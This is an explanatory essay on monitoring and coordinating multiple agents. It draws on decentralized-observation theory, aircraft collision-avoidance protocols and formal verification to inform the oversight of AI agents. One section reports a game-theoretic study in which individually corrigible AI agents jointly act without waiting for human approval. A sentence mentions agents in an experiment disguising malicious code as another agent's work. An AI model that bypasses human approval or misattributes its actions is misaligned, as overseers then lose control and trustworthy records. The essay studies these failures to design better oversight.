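Blocking a bad step in time is harder than recognizing it later, when all the guards can pool their records. But even the pooled records may not be enough, and it can be impossible to determine whether they are. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, studied several observers who each see some of a system's events. Tripakis later described the setup in *Decentralized Observation Problems*. Each observer records the events it sees in order and sends the record to a central point, which must decide whether the run was good or bad.

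A property is *jointly observable* if the observers' combined records are enough to tell good runs from bad ones. They are enough unless some good run and some bad run give each observer the same record in both. Suppose a review followed by a deployment is good and the reverse is bad. If one observer records only the review and another records only the deployment, their records don't show which came first.

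With one observer, a computer can always work out whether the record will be enough. Tripakis proved that with two or more, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system, even though each system is a simple finite-state machine. His proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in every case. Each tile in a given set has one word on its upper half and another on its lower half, and the task is to decide whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and bottom.

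Roughly, one can turn any puzzle into a question about records by building a system that makes a hidden choice at the start and then lays down tiles, spelling out the upper words in good runs and the lower words in bad ones. One observer sees which tiles appear, and the other sees only the letters. A good run and a bad run look the same to both observers exactly when they use the same tiles in the same order and spell the same text, which is a solution to the puzzle. An algorithm that could always answer this question about records would therefore solve every puzzle.

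Undecidability rules out a method that works for all systems, but a particular system may still be easy to analyze. Tripakis also identified versions of the problem that an algorithm can solve. In one, each observer sends a single yes or no, and the center accepts the run only if all of them say yes. In another, the observers can exchange messages during the run over a network that delivers every message in order and within a time limit.

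Tripakis and Rudie add a stricter condition, "at least one can tell", which an algorithm can check. It requires that, for every possible run, some observer can judge from its own record alone whether the run was good. This removes the need for a central point, but it excludes cases in which the observers could judge the run only by combining their records. For example, suppose a good run has equal numbers of requests and approvals and a bad run has more approvals. An observer that counts requests and another that counts approvals can distinguish the runs by comparing totals, but neither can do so alone.

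Overseers of AI agents can often avoid the problem by design. The theorem depends on losing the order in which different observers saw events. If the observers timestamp every record using a shared clock that is precise enough, the center can restore that order and build one complete log of everything they saw, which is the easy case. Tripakis set such clocks aside because they are often impractical for small devices on a network. They are more practical for agents that run in a company's own data center, where a single ordered log is probably one of the cheaper safety measures available.

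Time stamps help less with prevention, because a guard has to decide before the records are combined. In a 2001 paper, Tripakis proved that a related problem, in which separate controllers have to keep the system legal, is also undecidable. Wonham and colleagues report that the general control problem is undecidable too when messages between the agents arrive late, even if the delay is bounded.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

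The results so far concern checks that determine what an agent can do. Overseers of AI agents also hope to rely on what an agent *prefers* to do, and want agents to be *corrigible*, which means willing to accept correction from humans, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of individually corrigible agents is not always corrigible as a group.

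They build on a 2017 model of a single agent, the off-switch game. The agent can act, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. The action is worth u if it goes ahead, which may be negative, and nothing happens otherwise. The agent is unsure of u. The human knows u but makes mistakes, approving the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting is valuable because the human will usually stop a harmful action, but it has a cost because the human will sometimes stop a good one. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

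|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

So an agent defers when it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the human enough.

Now put two agents under the same human. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when the other agent is switched off. In their main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget, and the total is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit for waiting is then 0.5, so both agents pass the individual test, though only just. Together, they expect the following, with agent 1's figure first:

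| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 can do slightly better by launching without permission (0.41 instead of 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and after that neither has a reason to go back. Switching off is never the best choice for either agent, so the only stable outcome in which each picks a definite action is that both launch without permission. Launching prevents the human from running only the other agent's campaign, which the launching agent expects to lose money.

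Whether corrigibility carries over to the group depends on how the values of the two actions combine. If they add up, the other agent's contribution is the same whatever this agent does, so it cancels out of the comparison. Individually corrigible agents then remain corrigible together, however many there are. But even a small departure from addition can break this. Suppose an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, again with σ = 1 and β = 1, and acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. When the other agent acts, the first agent's expected contribution rises to 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so the first agent stops waiting.

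In general, an overseer should apply the single-agent test to what an agent's action *adds* once the other has acted. For agent 1 in the advertising example, this is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. By the agent's own beliefs, the mean is 0.384, well above the limit of 0.16, so it fails the test. The mean is lower than the 0.48 it expects from its campaign alone, but the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.16.

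The example is too specific for its numbers to predict how real AI agents will behave. The first agent to deviate gains only 0.02. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot talk, and each has fixed beliefs that the other knows, although they disagree sharply about which campaign is good. The result also depends on the human making mistakes. If the human always picked the best available option, waiting could never be worse than acting, because waiting only gives the human more to choose from. The theorem still establishes that testing an agent by itself cannot guarantee how it will treat human oversight when other agents are around.

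Sometimes the agents only need to trust each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise to wait would be enough to keep both waiting. Such a promise would not be enough in the advertising example, where agent 1 gains by launching even if it is certain agent 2 will wait.

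The product test suggests a more robust remedy, which is to remove each agent's ability to launch a campaign. Every combination of the remaining actions, waiting and switching off, then leaves the decision with the manager, so individual checks can enforce the rule that no campaign starts without the manager's approval. This holds whatever the agents believe about each other, as long as they can't get around the restriction. An overseer who can't impose such a restriction and has to rely on the agents' willingness to wait should test them together, with their goals in conflict.

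## Getting two agents to choose compatible actions

When separate checks can't enforce a joint property, the agents have to exchange some information before they act. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, designers of collision avoidance systems tried to build devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA's 2011 booklet on TCAS, one problem they could not overcome was that two aircraft need a reliable radio link to choose compatible maneuvers. The link in today's aircraft carries very little information, because a message that amounts to "do not climb" or "do not descend" is enough.

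### The protocol step by step

When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, the system on each one follows these rules:

1. On detecting a threat, check whether a message has arrived from the other aircraft.
2. If none has, choose a sense from the projected climb and descent, as against an aircraft without TCAS. If a maneuver that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude gives enough distance, choose that one.
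3. If a message has arrived, choose the sense it allows. (Since version 7.0 there has been an exception for some cases in which the other aircraft plans to cross altitudes.)
4. Choose the strength of the advisory independently.
5. Tell the other aircraft which sense to avoid, and repeat this every second while the advisory lasts. An aircraft that is going up sends "do not climb".
6. If both aircraft have chosen the same sense, the one with the higher Mode S address (the unique number of its transponder) switches.

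Katz and colleagues describe this as a leader and a follower: the aircraft with the lower address chooses, and the other chooses a compatible action. In the FAA's slightly different account, the two systems usually detect the threat at different moments, and whichever detects it first leads, whatever its address. The address matters when they choose simultaneously. It also matters if the aircraft later move unexpectedly, because only the aircraft with the lower address can then start a reversal. The other has to follow, and the rules allow only one such reversal per encounter.

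ACAS X sends the same messages but enforces them through its table of scores, where lower is better. Suppose the follower's table scores climbing at 0.010 and descending at 0.012, so the system would advise a climb by itself. When the system receives "do not climb", it adds a huge penalty to every upward advisory, which leaves descending with the lowest score.

One short message reduces the joint property to a check that the follower can make on its own action, without knowing anything more about the leader's plan. Any downward advisory is compatible, so the follower only has to find one that is strong enough.

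### Breaking ties with an arbitrary number

Two aircraft running identical systems need different roles, as the example with three altitudes showed. The projections in step 2 often send the higher aircraft up and the lower one down, but assigning roles by altitude is unreliable when the aircraft are almost level, which is when their choices are most likely to clash. Transponders report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, and measurements contain errors, so each aircraft may calculate that it is the higher one.

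Two aircraft can coordinate by comparing their Mode S addresses, which requires no measurement. Each address is unique, so both aircraft get the same answer. Random choices would also avoid the dependence on measurements, but the aircraft would choose incompatible actions half the time. After three rounds, one pair in eight would still be in conflict, and pilots in the other pairs might have heard several contradictory instructions.

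The arbitrary number decides only which aircraft gives way. It would be a bad way to decide what the aircraft should do, so the leader still chooses its sense from their positions and speeds. When the aircraft are nearly level, "you climb, I descend" and the reverse usually work about equally well, so little is lost by letting the number decide which one gives way.

An operator who runs several copies of one AI model can easily number them and, when two agents claim the same file at once, give it to the one with the lower number. This works only if agents can't change their numbers or use another agent's. In Anthropic's backend experiment, agents disguised malicious code as another agent's work, so the operator's software should attach the number to each request.

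### Simultaneous choices and lost messages

*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, a master's thesis at MIT (Asmar, 2013), includes a simulation of ACAS X in which both aircraft's systems advise a climb at the same time, eighteen seconds into the encounter. A second later, the follower receives "do not climb" and changes its advice to a descent. Neither aircraft has started to climb by then, because the simulated pilots take five seconds to react to a first advisory.

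Repeating the messages every second also protects against losing one. An aircraft that has received nothing chooses as if the other had no TCAS, which may produce a clash, but the next message that arrives reveals it. Each message also includes bits that let the receiver check the message's consistency before acting on it. If every message from the lower-numbered aircraft were lost, the other would never be told to switch, and the FAA's rules would leave the clash in place. This seems to be rare at most, since as of 2013 Asmar knew of no case in which two coordinating TCAS units had given incompatible advisories.

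The protocol can tolerate an occasional clash because messages travel much faster than aircraft move, which leaves time to resolve it. Software agents often don't have that time. If two of them can each delete a backup within a few milliseconds, they have to settle which goes first before either one acts.

### What coordination adds

Asmar also measured what happens without the protocol. He simulated 1.3 million encounters in which both aircraft had an early version of ACAS X, and expressed the number of near mid-air collisions as a percentage of the number when neither aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

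| Coordination | Near mid-air collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 5.33% |
| Follower obeys the leader | 0.66% |
| With three refinements | 0.29% |
| With four refinements | 0.19% |

The uncoordinated systems prevented most near mid-air collisions, but more than half of the remaining ones would not have happened if neither aircraft had a system. In the same set of encounters, when the aircraft coordinated but one pilot never responded, between 2.2% and 2.7% of near mid-air collisions remained. Two good systems acting without coordination were therefore about twice as dangerous as a coordinated pair in which only one pilot responded. Adding a second automated safeguard to a group of AI agents could be the same mistake if both safeguards can act on the same problem.

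The refinements correct side effects of the basic rule:

- If the follower issues an advisory first, the leader has to respect it, because the follower's pilot has probably begun to respond.
- The leader's system adds a cost to advisories that conflict with the follower's.
- When the follower has to give up its preferred sense, its system can't fall back on "no advisory". Otherwise the pilot might hear a climb instruction, then nothing, then an instruction to descend.
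- Both systems avoid changing their advice for a few seconds after a message arrives, which gives the other pilot time to react.

Together they cut the remaining risk by more than two-thirds. An agent that obeys every message can still behave badly if it drops a task whenever it loses a tie-break, or changes its plan before the other agent has had time to respond.

### Choosing the best joint action

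In principle, the aircraft could do better by sharing all their measurements and choosing the best pair of maneuvers. A table for this would hold a cost J(s, a₁, a₂) for each situation and each pair of advisories. Each aircraft would carry out its half of the lowest-cost pair, rather than being limited to the options the other had left open.

Both aircraft need the same picture of the situation, and Katz and colleagues note that this approach has trouble when uncertainty is high. If the two pictures differ, each aircraft may calculate a different best pair of actions, and the actions they then take may be incompatible. Avoiding this would take much more communication than TCAS messages provide, and ACAS X had to work with the existing messages.

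The table would also be much larger. Asmar's version covers about 15 million situations and 11 advisories. Tracking the other aircraft's advisory as well, which has 19 possible states, would raise this to about 287 million situations, each with 121 pairs of advisories. If the aircraft don't share their measurements, finding the best joint strategy is harder still. The number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, and even finding a solution guaranteed to be close to the best is intractable in general. Asmar cites earlier work on ACAS X that tried a simplified joint optimization and found that the leader-and-follower scheme performed better.

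Asmar tested whether the aircraft could coordinate without announcing their choices. The follower calculated what the leader would do and chose the opposite. With perfect measurements, 0.86% of near mid-air collisions remained. With realistic sensor errors, 3.48% remained, because the follower was often wrong about what the leader saw. The full protocol, with the same errors and the same set of advisories, left 0.25%. An agent's message stating its choice is much more reliable than another agent's prediction of that choice, even when both run the same software.

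He also tried recalculating the table assuming that the other aircraft carried ACAS X and would respond to it. This reduced the remaining risk by 6.5% when the assumption was true. But the risk rose by 8% or 25% against aircraft without a collision avoidance system, depending on the type of transponder, and it also rose when the other pilot was slow or didn't respond. He recommended the simpler scheme, which benefits from cooperation but doesn't depend on it. The same choice seems sensible for AI agents that will sometimes meet agents from other companies.

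### Old and new equipment

ACAS X can coordinate with TCAS while both are in use, because the message does not include how the sender reached its decision. TCAS uses rules and ACAS X uses a table of scores, but each can choose an upward or downward sense, exclude that sense for the other aircraft, and obey an exclusion it receives.

TCAS had already changed under this arrangement, with version 7.0 introducing reversals between coordinating aircraft. The FAA notes that only the aircraft that starts a reversal needs version 7.0 or later. The other can run any version because it only has to follow a new message.

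In Asmar's simulations, mixed pairs were about as safe as two aircraft with TCAS. With two TCAS units, 0.25% of near mid-air collisions remained, compared with 0.21% when TCAS led ACAS X, 0.26% when ACAS X led TCAS, and 0.19% with two ACAS X units. ACAS X also disturbed pilots less. In mixed pairs, it issued advisories in 17% of encounters, and TCAS in 47%. However, two ACAS X units caused about twice as many near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without any system (0.10% against 0.05%). Asmar thought this might need further investigation, though ACAS X prevented enough others to leave fewer overall.

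### Turning left and right

The vertical protocol is simple because "up" is the same direction for both aircraft, whereas "right" depends on each aircraft's heading. If two aircraft meet head-on, one flying east and the other west, a right turn takes the first south and the second north, so they should both turn right or both turn left. If one eastbound aircraft is overtaking another, right turns take both south, so one should turn right and the other left. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination depends on their positions and speeds.

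Large airliners avoid this problem because TCAS and ACAS Xa give only vertical advice. Their sensors would also make it harder to advise turns. In Asmar's model of the TCAS sensor, the direction to the other aircraft has a standard error of 10 degrees, which is about half a nautical mile at a distance of three nautical miles. But many unmanned aircraft can't climb or descend quickly, so ACAS Xu, the version for them, also advises turns.

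ACAS Xu needs an extra table to coordinate these turns. Its designers produced it with the same kind of optimization as the main table, but the options were messages instead of maneuvers. In flight, the leader looks up its own turn, then whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right". The follower doesn't have to work out which kind of encounter it is in.

Combining horizontal and vertical instructions creates another difficulty. *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) points out that an unmanned aircraft told to turn may still be free to climb or descend. If a nearby airliner is climbing to avoid it, an unplanned climb by the unmanned aircraft could undo the airliner's maneuver.

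AI agents also face choices where it isn't obvious whether they should match or differ. Agents working for two programmers need different names for their branches but the same format for the data their programs exchange. A general rule to "do the opposite of the other agent" would keep the branch names distinct but make the data formats incompatible, so the operator has to specify whether the agents should match or differ on each shared decision.

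### The factors of 8 and 62

The factors of 8 (one aircraft with TCAS) and 62 (both) come from Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, and they refer to near mid-air collisions. The researchers simulated 500,000 encounters between two aircraft, using a statistical model built from nine months of American radar data. They then calculated the risk ratio:

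risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with TCAS) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

The factor is one divided by this ratio. With version 7.0 on both aircraft the ratio was 1.61%, which gives 62. In a million encounters, about 3,100 near mid-air collisions would fall to about 50. Version 7.1 did slightly better, with a factor of 63. The table compares the American results for version 7.0 with earlier ones from a European model:

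| Aircraft with TCAS | Pilots | American model | European model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Responds | 8 | 4 |
| Both | Both respond | 62 | 50 |
| Both | One ignores the advisory | 10 | 4 |

The European encounters were harder for TCAS because more of the aircraft were climbing or descending, which makes their future altitude difficult to predict. Asmar's figure of 0.25% for two TCAS units, from a different set of encounters, corresponds to a much higher factor of almost 400. It is therefore safer to use these numbers to compare arrangements within one study than to treat them as fixed properties of TCAS.

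The factor of 62 also assumes that both pilots respond to every advisory, with the same delay and acceleration as in the opening example. If one pilot ignores the advisory, most of the benefit of the second unit disappears, or all of it in the European model. In the American model, near mid-air collisions that happen only because of TCAS become about 14 times as common, since the pilot who responds may be maneuvering into the other's path.

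Espindle and colleagues acknowledge that real pilots do not always respond to advisories. If one pilot ignored the advisory in 10% of encounters and both responded in the rest, the average risk ratio would be 0.9 × 1.61% + 0.1 × 9.85% = 2.43%, and the risk reduction would fall from a factor of 62 to about 41.

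## Proving one aircraft's advice safe and finding where it is not

A coordination protocol can ensure that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down, but each advisory also has to work. With TCAS, engineers can read the rules behind an advisory, but the ACAS X score table covers hundreds of billions of situations, too many to review one by one. Simulated encounters test only a sample of them. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) sought a mathematical proof instead. They had FAA funding and worked with the ACAS X developers on run 13, then the latest version of the table for airliners.

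They could not hope to prove that ACAS X always prevents a near mid-air collision, because no system can. If two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and already very close, no maneuver will help. They asked instead when a particular advisory is certain to work if the pilot follows it. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Write down a model of how the two aircraft can move.
2. For each advisory, work out its *safe region*, the set of relative positions and speeds from which following it avoids a near mid-air collision.
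3. Prove with theorem-proving software that the region has this property.
4. Go through the score table and check whether each situation lies in the safe region of the advisory that the table gives there.

Only the last step involves the score table. When the developers change the table, they can repeat the comparison without a new proof.

### A model of the flight

In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, possibly climbing or descending. The ownship doesn't turn either, but its pilot can change its vertical speed. The system has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

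The model represents each of its 16 advisories with two numbers. The first is a target vertical speed, and the second is +1 if the pilot must stay at or above the target and −1 if the pilot must stay at or below it. "Do not climb" is a target of zero with −1. A pilot who is not yet complying must accelerate toward the target at a quarter of g or more. The pilot may otherwise fly in any way the advisory allows, such as climbing at 3,000 feet per minute when the target is a minimum of 1,500, so the proof has to cover every allowed response.

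Because neither aircraft turns, the researchers could reduce the problem from three dimensions to two. A near mid-air collision happens when the intruder enters a cylinder around the ownship, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below. Seen from above, the intruder moves in a straight line relative to the ownship. If that line passes 300 feet to one side, the intruder is within the cylinder's radius for 400 feet before and after its closest point, since √(500² − 300²) = 400. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of 400 feet instead of 500.

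### The safe region for a climb

The simplest case is a head-on encounter in which the pilot responds immediately to an instruction to climb. The researchers follow the slowest climb that the advisory allows, in which the ownship accelerates at exactly a = g/4 until it reaches the target speed and then holds that speed. After t seconds it has gained this much height relative to the intruder:

H(t) = vt + ½at², while t is less than (V − v)/a,

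H(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/2a, from then on.

Here v is the ownship's vertical speed at the start and V is its target vertical speed, both measured relative to the intruder. If the intruder is descending at 50 feet per second, for example, both are 50 feet per second higher than the ownship's instruments would show.

Let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft at the start, u the speed at which that distance shrinks, and h the intruder's height above the ownship, which is negative if the intruder is lower. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t from zero onward,

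|r − ut| > 500 or h − H(t) < −100.

The intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the ownship. A pilot who obeys the advisory will be at or above the path of the slowest climb that complies with it, and climbing faster only increases the distance from an intruder below. Checking that one path therefore covers infinitely many responses. For a downward advisory, the same argument applies with up and down reversed.

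Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the ownship receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The ownship takes 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is still more than 500 feet away at that point.

The formula becomes much stricter once the model includes the pilot's reaction time. Until the pilot responds, the model allows any vertical acceleration up to a third of g, including in the wrong direction. In three seconds, the ownship could lose 48 feet and be descending at 32 feet per second. It would then not get 100 feet above the intruder until about 17 seconds after the advisory. A three-second delay therefore adds more than 11 seconds to the warning time that the proof requires.

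### The proof

The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems in which a computer makes separate decisions while physical objects move continuously. What they proved has the form

p → [α] q,

which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of α. Here p is the condition that the intruder starts in the safe region of the first advisory, and q is the absence of a near mid-air collision. The program α is a loop. In each round, the system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft move according to their equations of motion for any length of time. The loop can repeat as often as it likes, so the theorem still holds if the advice changes several times, as long as each new advisory is safe too.

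The condition "at every time t" suits a proof, but a computer would take too long to evaluate it hundreds of billions of times. The researchers therefore wrote a second formula that traces the edge of the region as a series of straight lines and parabolas, and proved the two formulas equivalent. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report in a longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, that they had first tried to prove the fast formula correct directly and found this much harder. Engineers who want a fast, proven check can likewise start with a formula that is easier to prove correct, then prove the fast one equivalent to it.

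### Checking 648 billion points

ACAS X stores its scores for a grid of situations and interpolates between them. In run 13, seven quantities define a point on the grid: the horizontal distance (101 values), the relative horizontal speed (187), its angle (37), the difference in altitude (45), the vertical speed of each aircraft (25 each) and the state of the previous advisory (33). The grid therefore has 648,591,384,375 points, and the researchers compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all of them.

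| Pilot's response | Counterexamples | Safe or unresolvable |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 15.2 billion (2.3%) | 633.4 billion (97.7%) |
| Immediate | 15.6 billion (2.4%) | 633.0 billion (97.6%) |

A point counts as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the safety formula there and another available advisory passes. If no advisory passes, the point is "unresolvable". The 97.7% figure combines unresolvable points with safe ones, so the researchers did not prove that 97.7% of the advice is safe.

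Unlike the 2015 results, the later account separates the safe points from the unresolvable ones, though for a smaller comparison. That comparison covers about 196 billion points where no earlier advisory was in force. With a three-second delay and the same limit on the pilot's acceleration, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15.0 billion counterexamples and 11.6 billion unresolvable points, leaving about 86% of the points safe.

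These percentages are shares of grid points, not the chance of getting bad advice in flight. Many of the points describe situations that rarely occur, and the designers spaced the points unevenly. Altitude differences go up in steps of 50 feet when the aircraft are within 400 feet of each other vertically, but the last step is 4,000 feet.

A counterexample also doesn't have to end in a near mid-air collision, because the formula is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and it assumes the worst pilot response that the model allows. At an unresolvable point, there may still be a way to avoid a collision that the formula misses.

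### A "do not climb" that ruins a safe crossing

One counterexample is simple enough to work out by hand. The intruder is 1,200 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing head-on at 180 feet per second, so they will pass each other after 4,000/180 = 22.2 seconds.

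If the ownship continues to climb, it gains 1,111 feet in that time. The intruder loses 1,111 feet and ends up 89 feet above the ownship's starting altitude. The ownship is therefore 1,022 feet higher when they pass. The two aircraft are at the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, so neither aircraft is in danger.

But the run 13 table advises "do not climb". A pilot who responds immediately reduces the climb from 50 feet per second to zero at a quarter of g, or 8.04 feet per second squared. This takes 6.2 seconds, and in that time the ownship gains

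50² / (2 × 8.04) = 155 feet.

It then flies level. When the two pass, the intruder is 89 feet above the ownship's starting altitude, so the vertical distance is only about 67 feet. This is a near mid-air collision. The worst moment comes slightly earlier, at 20.9 seconds, when the aircraft are at exactly the same altitude and about 240 feet apart.

The table had a better option, "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which satisfies the formula even if the pilot immediately slows the climb to exactly that rate. After 19.4 seconds, when the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally, the ownship would have gained 486 feet and be 258 feet above the intruder, with the vertical gap still growing.

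Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and concluded that a major cause was its inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing. In this encounter, the same advice can be good or dangerous depending on when the aircraft pass each other. If they had been due to pass after 12 seconds, continuing to climb would have caused a collision, and "do not climb" would have kept them about 445 feet apart.

As a result, the developers began improving the timing estimate. The ACAS X team had also found a very similar case independently through simulation and was correcting it in a later version. However, the comparison covered every point on the grid, so it could also show how many other points had the same kind of problem.

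In some counterexamples, the table gave no advisory when one was needed. In one, the intruder was 1,000 feet above a level ownship, only 150 feet away horizontally, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. In the model, giving no advisory counts as safe only if some advisory will still be safe one second later. Here none was, because the pilot might start to climb during that second. An immediate instruction to descend would have worked.

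### Advice that a later advisory can correct

The developers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X is designed to avoid disturbing pilots, so it often begins with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and gives a stronger one only if the danger grows. The 2015 comparison checked whether an advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. When the researchers ran some of the counterexamples through the complete system, it resolved many of them by issuing another advisory in time.

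In response, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test an upward advisory, they calculate the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach by the time the pilot begins to follow a second advisory. The advisory is safeable if the strongest climb from the lowest position would keep the ownship above the intruder, or if the strongest descent from the highest position would keep it below. They proved this test correct in KeYmaera X, a newer version of the theorem prover, and repeated the comparison, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers.

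The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The remaining ones are more worrying because at these points the first advisory may already rule out a safe outcome that was possible a moment before.

In one of them, the ownship was descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder was 300 feet above it and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. They were 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly. The table's advice was to maintain the descent. But the strongest descent that ACAS X can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, which is slower than the intruder's, so the ownship couldn't escape downward, and by the time a reversal could take effect, it was too late to escape upward. An instruction to climb at the start would have resolved the encounter. The researchers turned cases like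 this into short test encounters and gave them to the developers.

The first property was precise and its proof was correct, but the engineers who had to use the results found the property too strict. Safety properties for AI agents can have the same problem. Under a rule that every action must be safe forever, an agent would fail if it drafted a bad change and then fixed it before anyone used it. It is often better to check whether a safe way out remains, which requires the overseer to know which corrections will still be possible later.

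### Gaps between the proof and the real system

The comparison examined only the grid points, but real aircraft are nearly always between them. Interpolation can produce advice that is not the best at any neighboring point. Suppose lower scores are better and three advisories score 0, 10 and 4 at one point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. Halfway between, the averages are 5, 5 and 4, so the third advisory is chosen although it came second at both points. The safe regions apply everywhere, so the spaces between grid points could in principle be checked too, but the researchers left that for later work.

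They also assumed perfect sensors and examined only the stored scores, leaving out the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight, for example to prevent a descent close to the ground or to enforce coordination. Including these penalties would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger.

Leaving out the coordination costs has a bigger consequence because the proof also assumes that the intruder flies straight and has no collision avoidance system. In the opening example, two airliners are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from meeting. With a three-second pilot delay, a climb needs about 17 seconds of warning, so "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" is in the safe region for each of them. Both proofs are valid, but each assumes that the other aircraft stays level. If both pilots climb, they still end up at the same altitude.

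Although large, the verification of run 13 covered only one aircraft's advice. It did not prove that two equipped aircraft are safe together, because their safety also depends on the coordination protocol, which the proof did not include. Later work such as *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to an intruder that maneuvers.

The method is still useful to an overseer of AI agents because it defines safety separately from the system that chooses the actions. Jeannin and colleagues talked with the developers of ACAS X about three ways to build the safe regions into it. One was to penalize unsafe advisories heavily when the computer optimizes the table, and another was to add a similar penalty in flight. The third was to check the final advisory in flight and replace it if it was outside its safe region.

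A check of the last kind uses only the situation and the proposed action, so it would work just as well if a neural network had chosen the action for reasons nobody could follow. The hard part is modeling what the action will do. An aircraft's motion follows a few equations, and an account balance follows even simpler ones, so an operator could probably prove limits on an agent that moves money between accounts. It is much harder to see what the equations would be for an agent that writes emails.

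### Neural networks in place of the table

Researchers have tested this kind of verification on neural networks, using prototypes of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. An early table for its turn advisories took more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for computers certified for aircraft. The developers explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network handled one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lost vertical separation.

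*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving statements about these networks. Each network contains 300 units that calculate max(0, x). A unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Fixing which units are on leaves only linear arithmetic, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of these because it splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the others.

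The researchers tested ten properties, most of which describe sensible behavior. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, the network should never output "clear of conflict". The program proved that this property held for all 42 networks it applied to. It found a counterexample to another property, which concerned only one network. When the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, that network should either continue the turn or end it, but for one input it did neither. Its output for that input differed from the original table, and the researchers expected to fix this by retraining the network.

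Some of these proofs took days, and a few never finished. Software has improved since then. The same networks and properties are still a standard benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed less than two minutes for each of 186 tests.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single answer from a network. None of them guarantees that the aircraft will stay apart, which depends on the advice given each second and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the aircraft would stay apart in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

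The analysis started from near mid-air collisions and worked backward. It divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and latest advisory. For each group, it calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It then went back another second, and so on. If eventually no situations remain, the system is safe. If any can be traced back to a distance of 10 nautical miles, where the system switches on, an ordinary encounter can end in a near mid-air collision.

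To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. Whenever they found a collision in this rounded system, they replayed it with the exact values.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, even though the sensors were perfect, the ownship obeyed every advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight. In the most troubling failure, a fast intruder was coming up from behind while the ownship was already moving away from its path, and the networks' advice turned the ownship back into it. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near mid-air collision. The likely cause was the way the system measures angles. When the intruder moves slightly past the point directly behind the ownship, the angle changes from −180 to +180 degrees, so a small movement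 produces a huge jump in the network's input.

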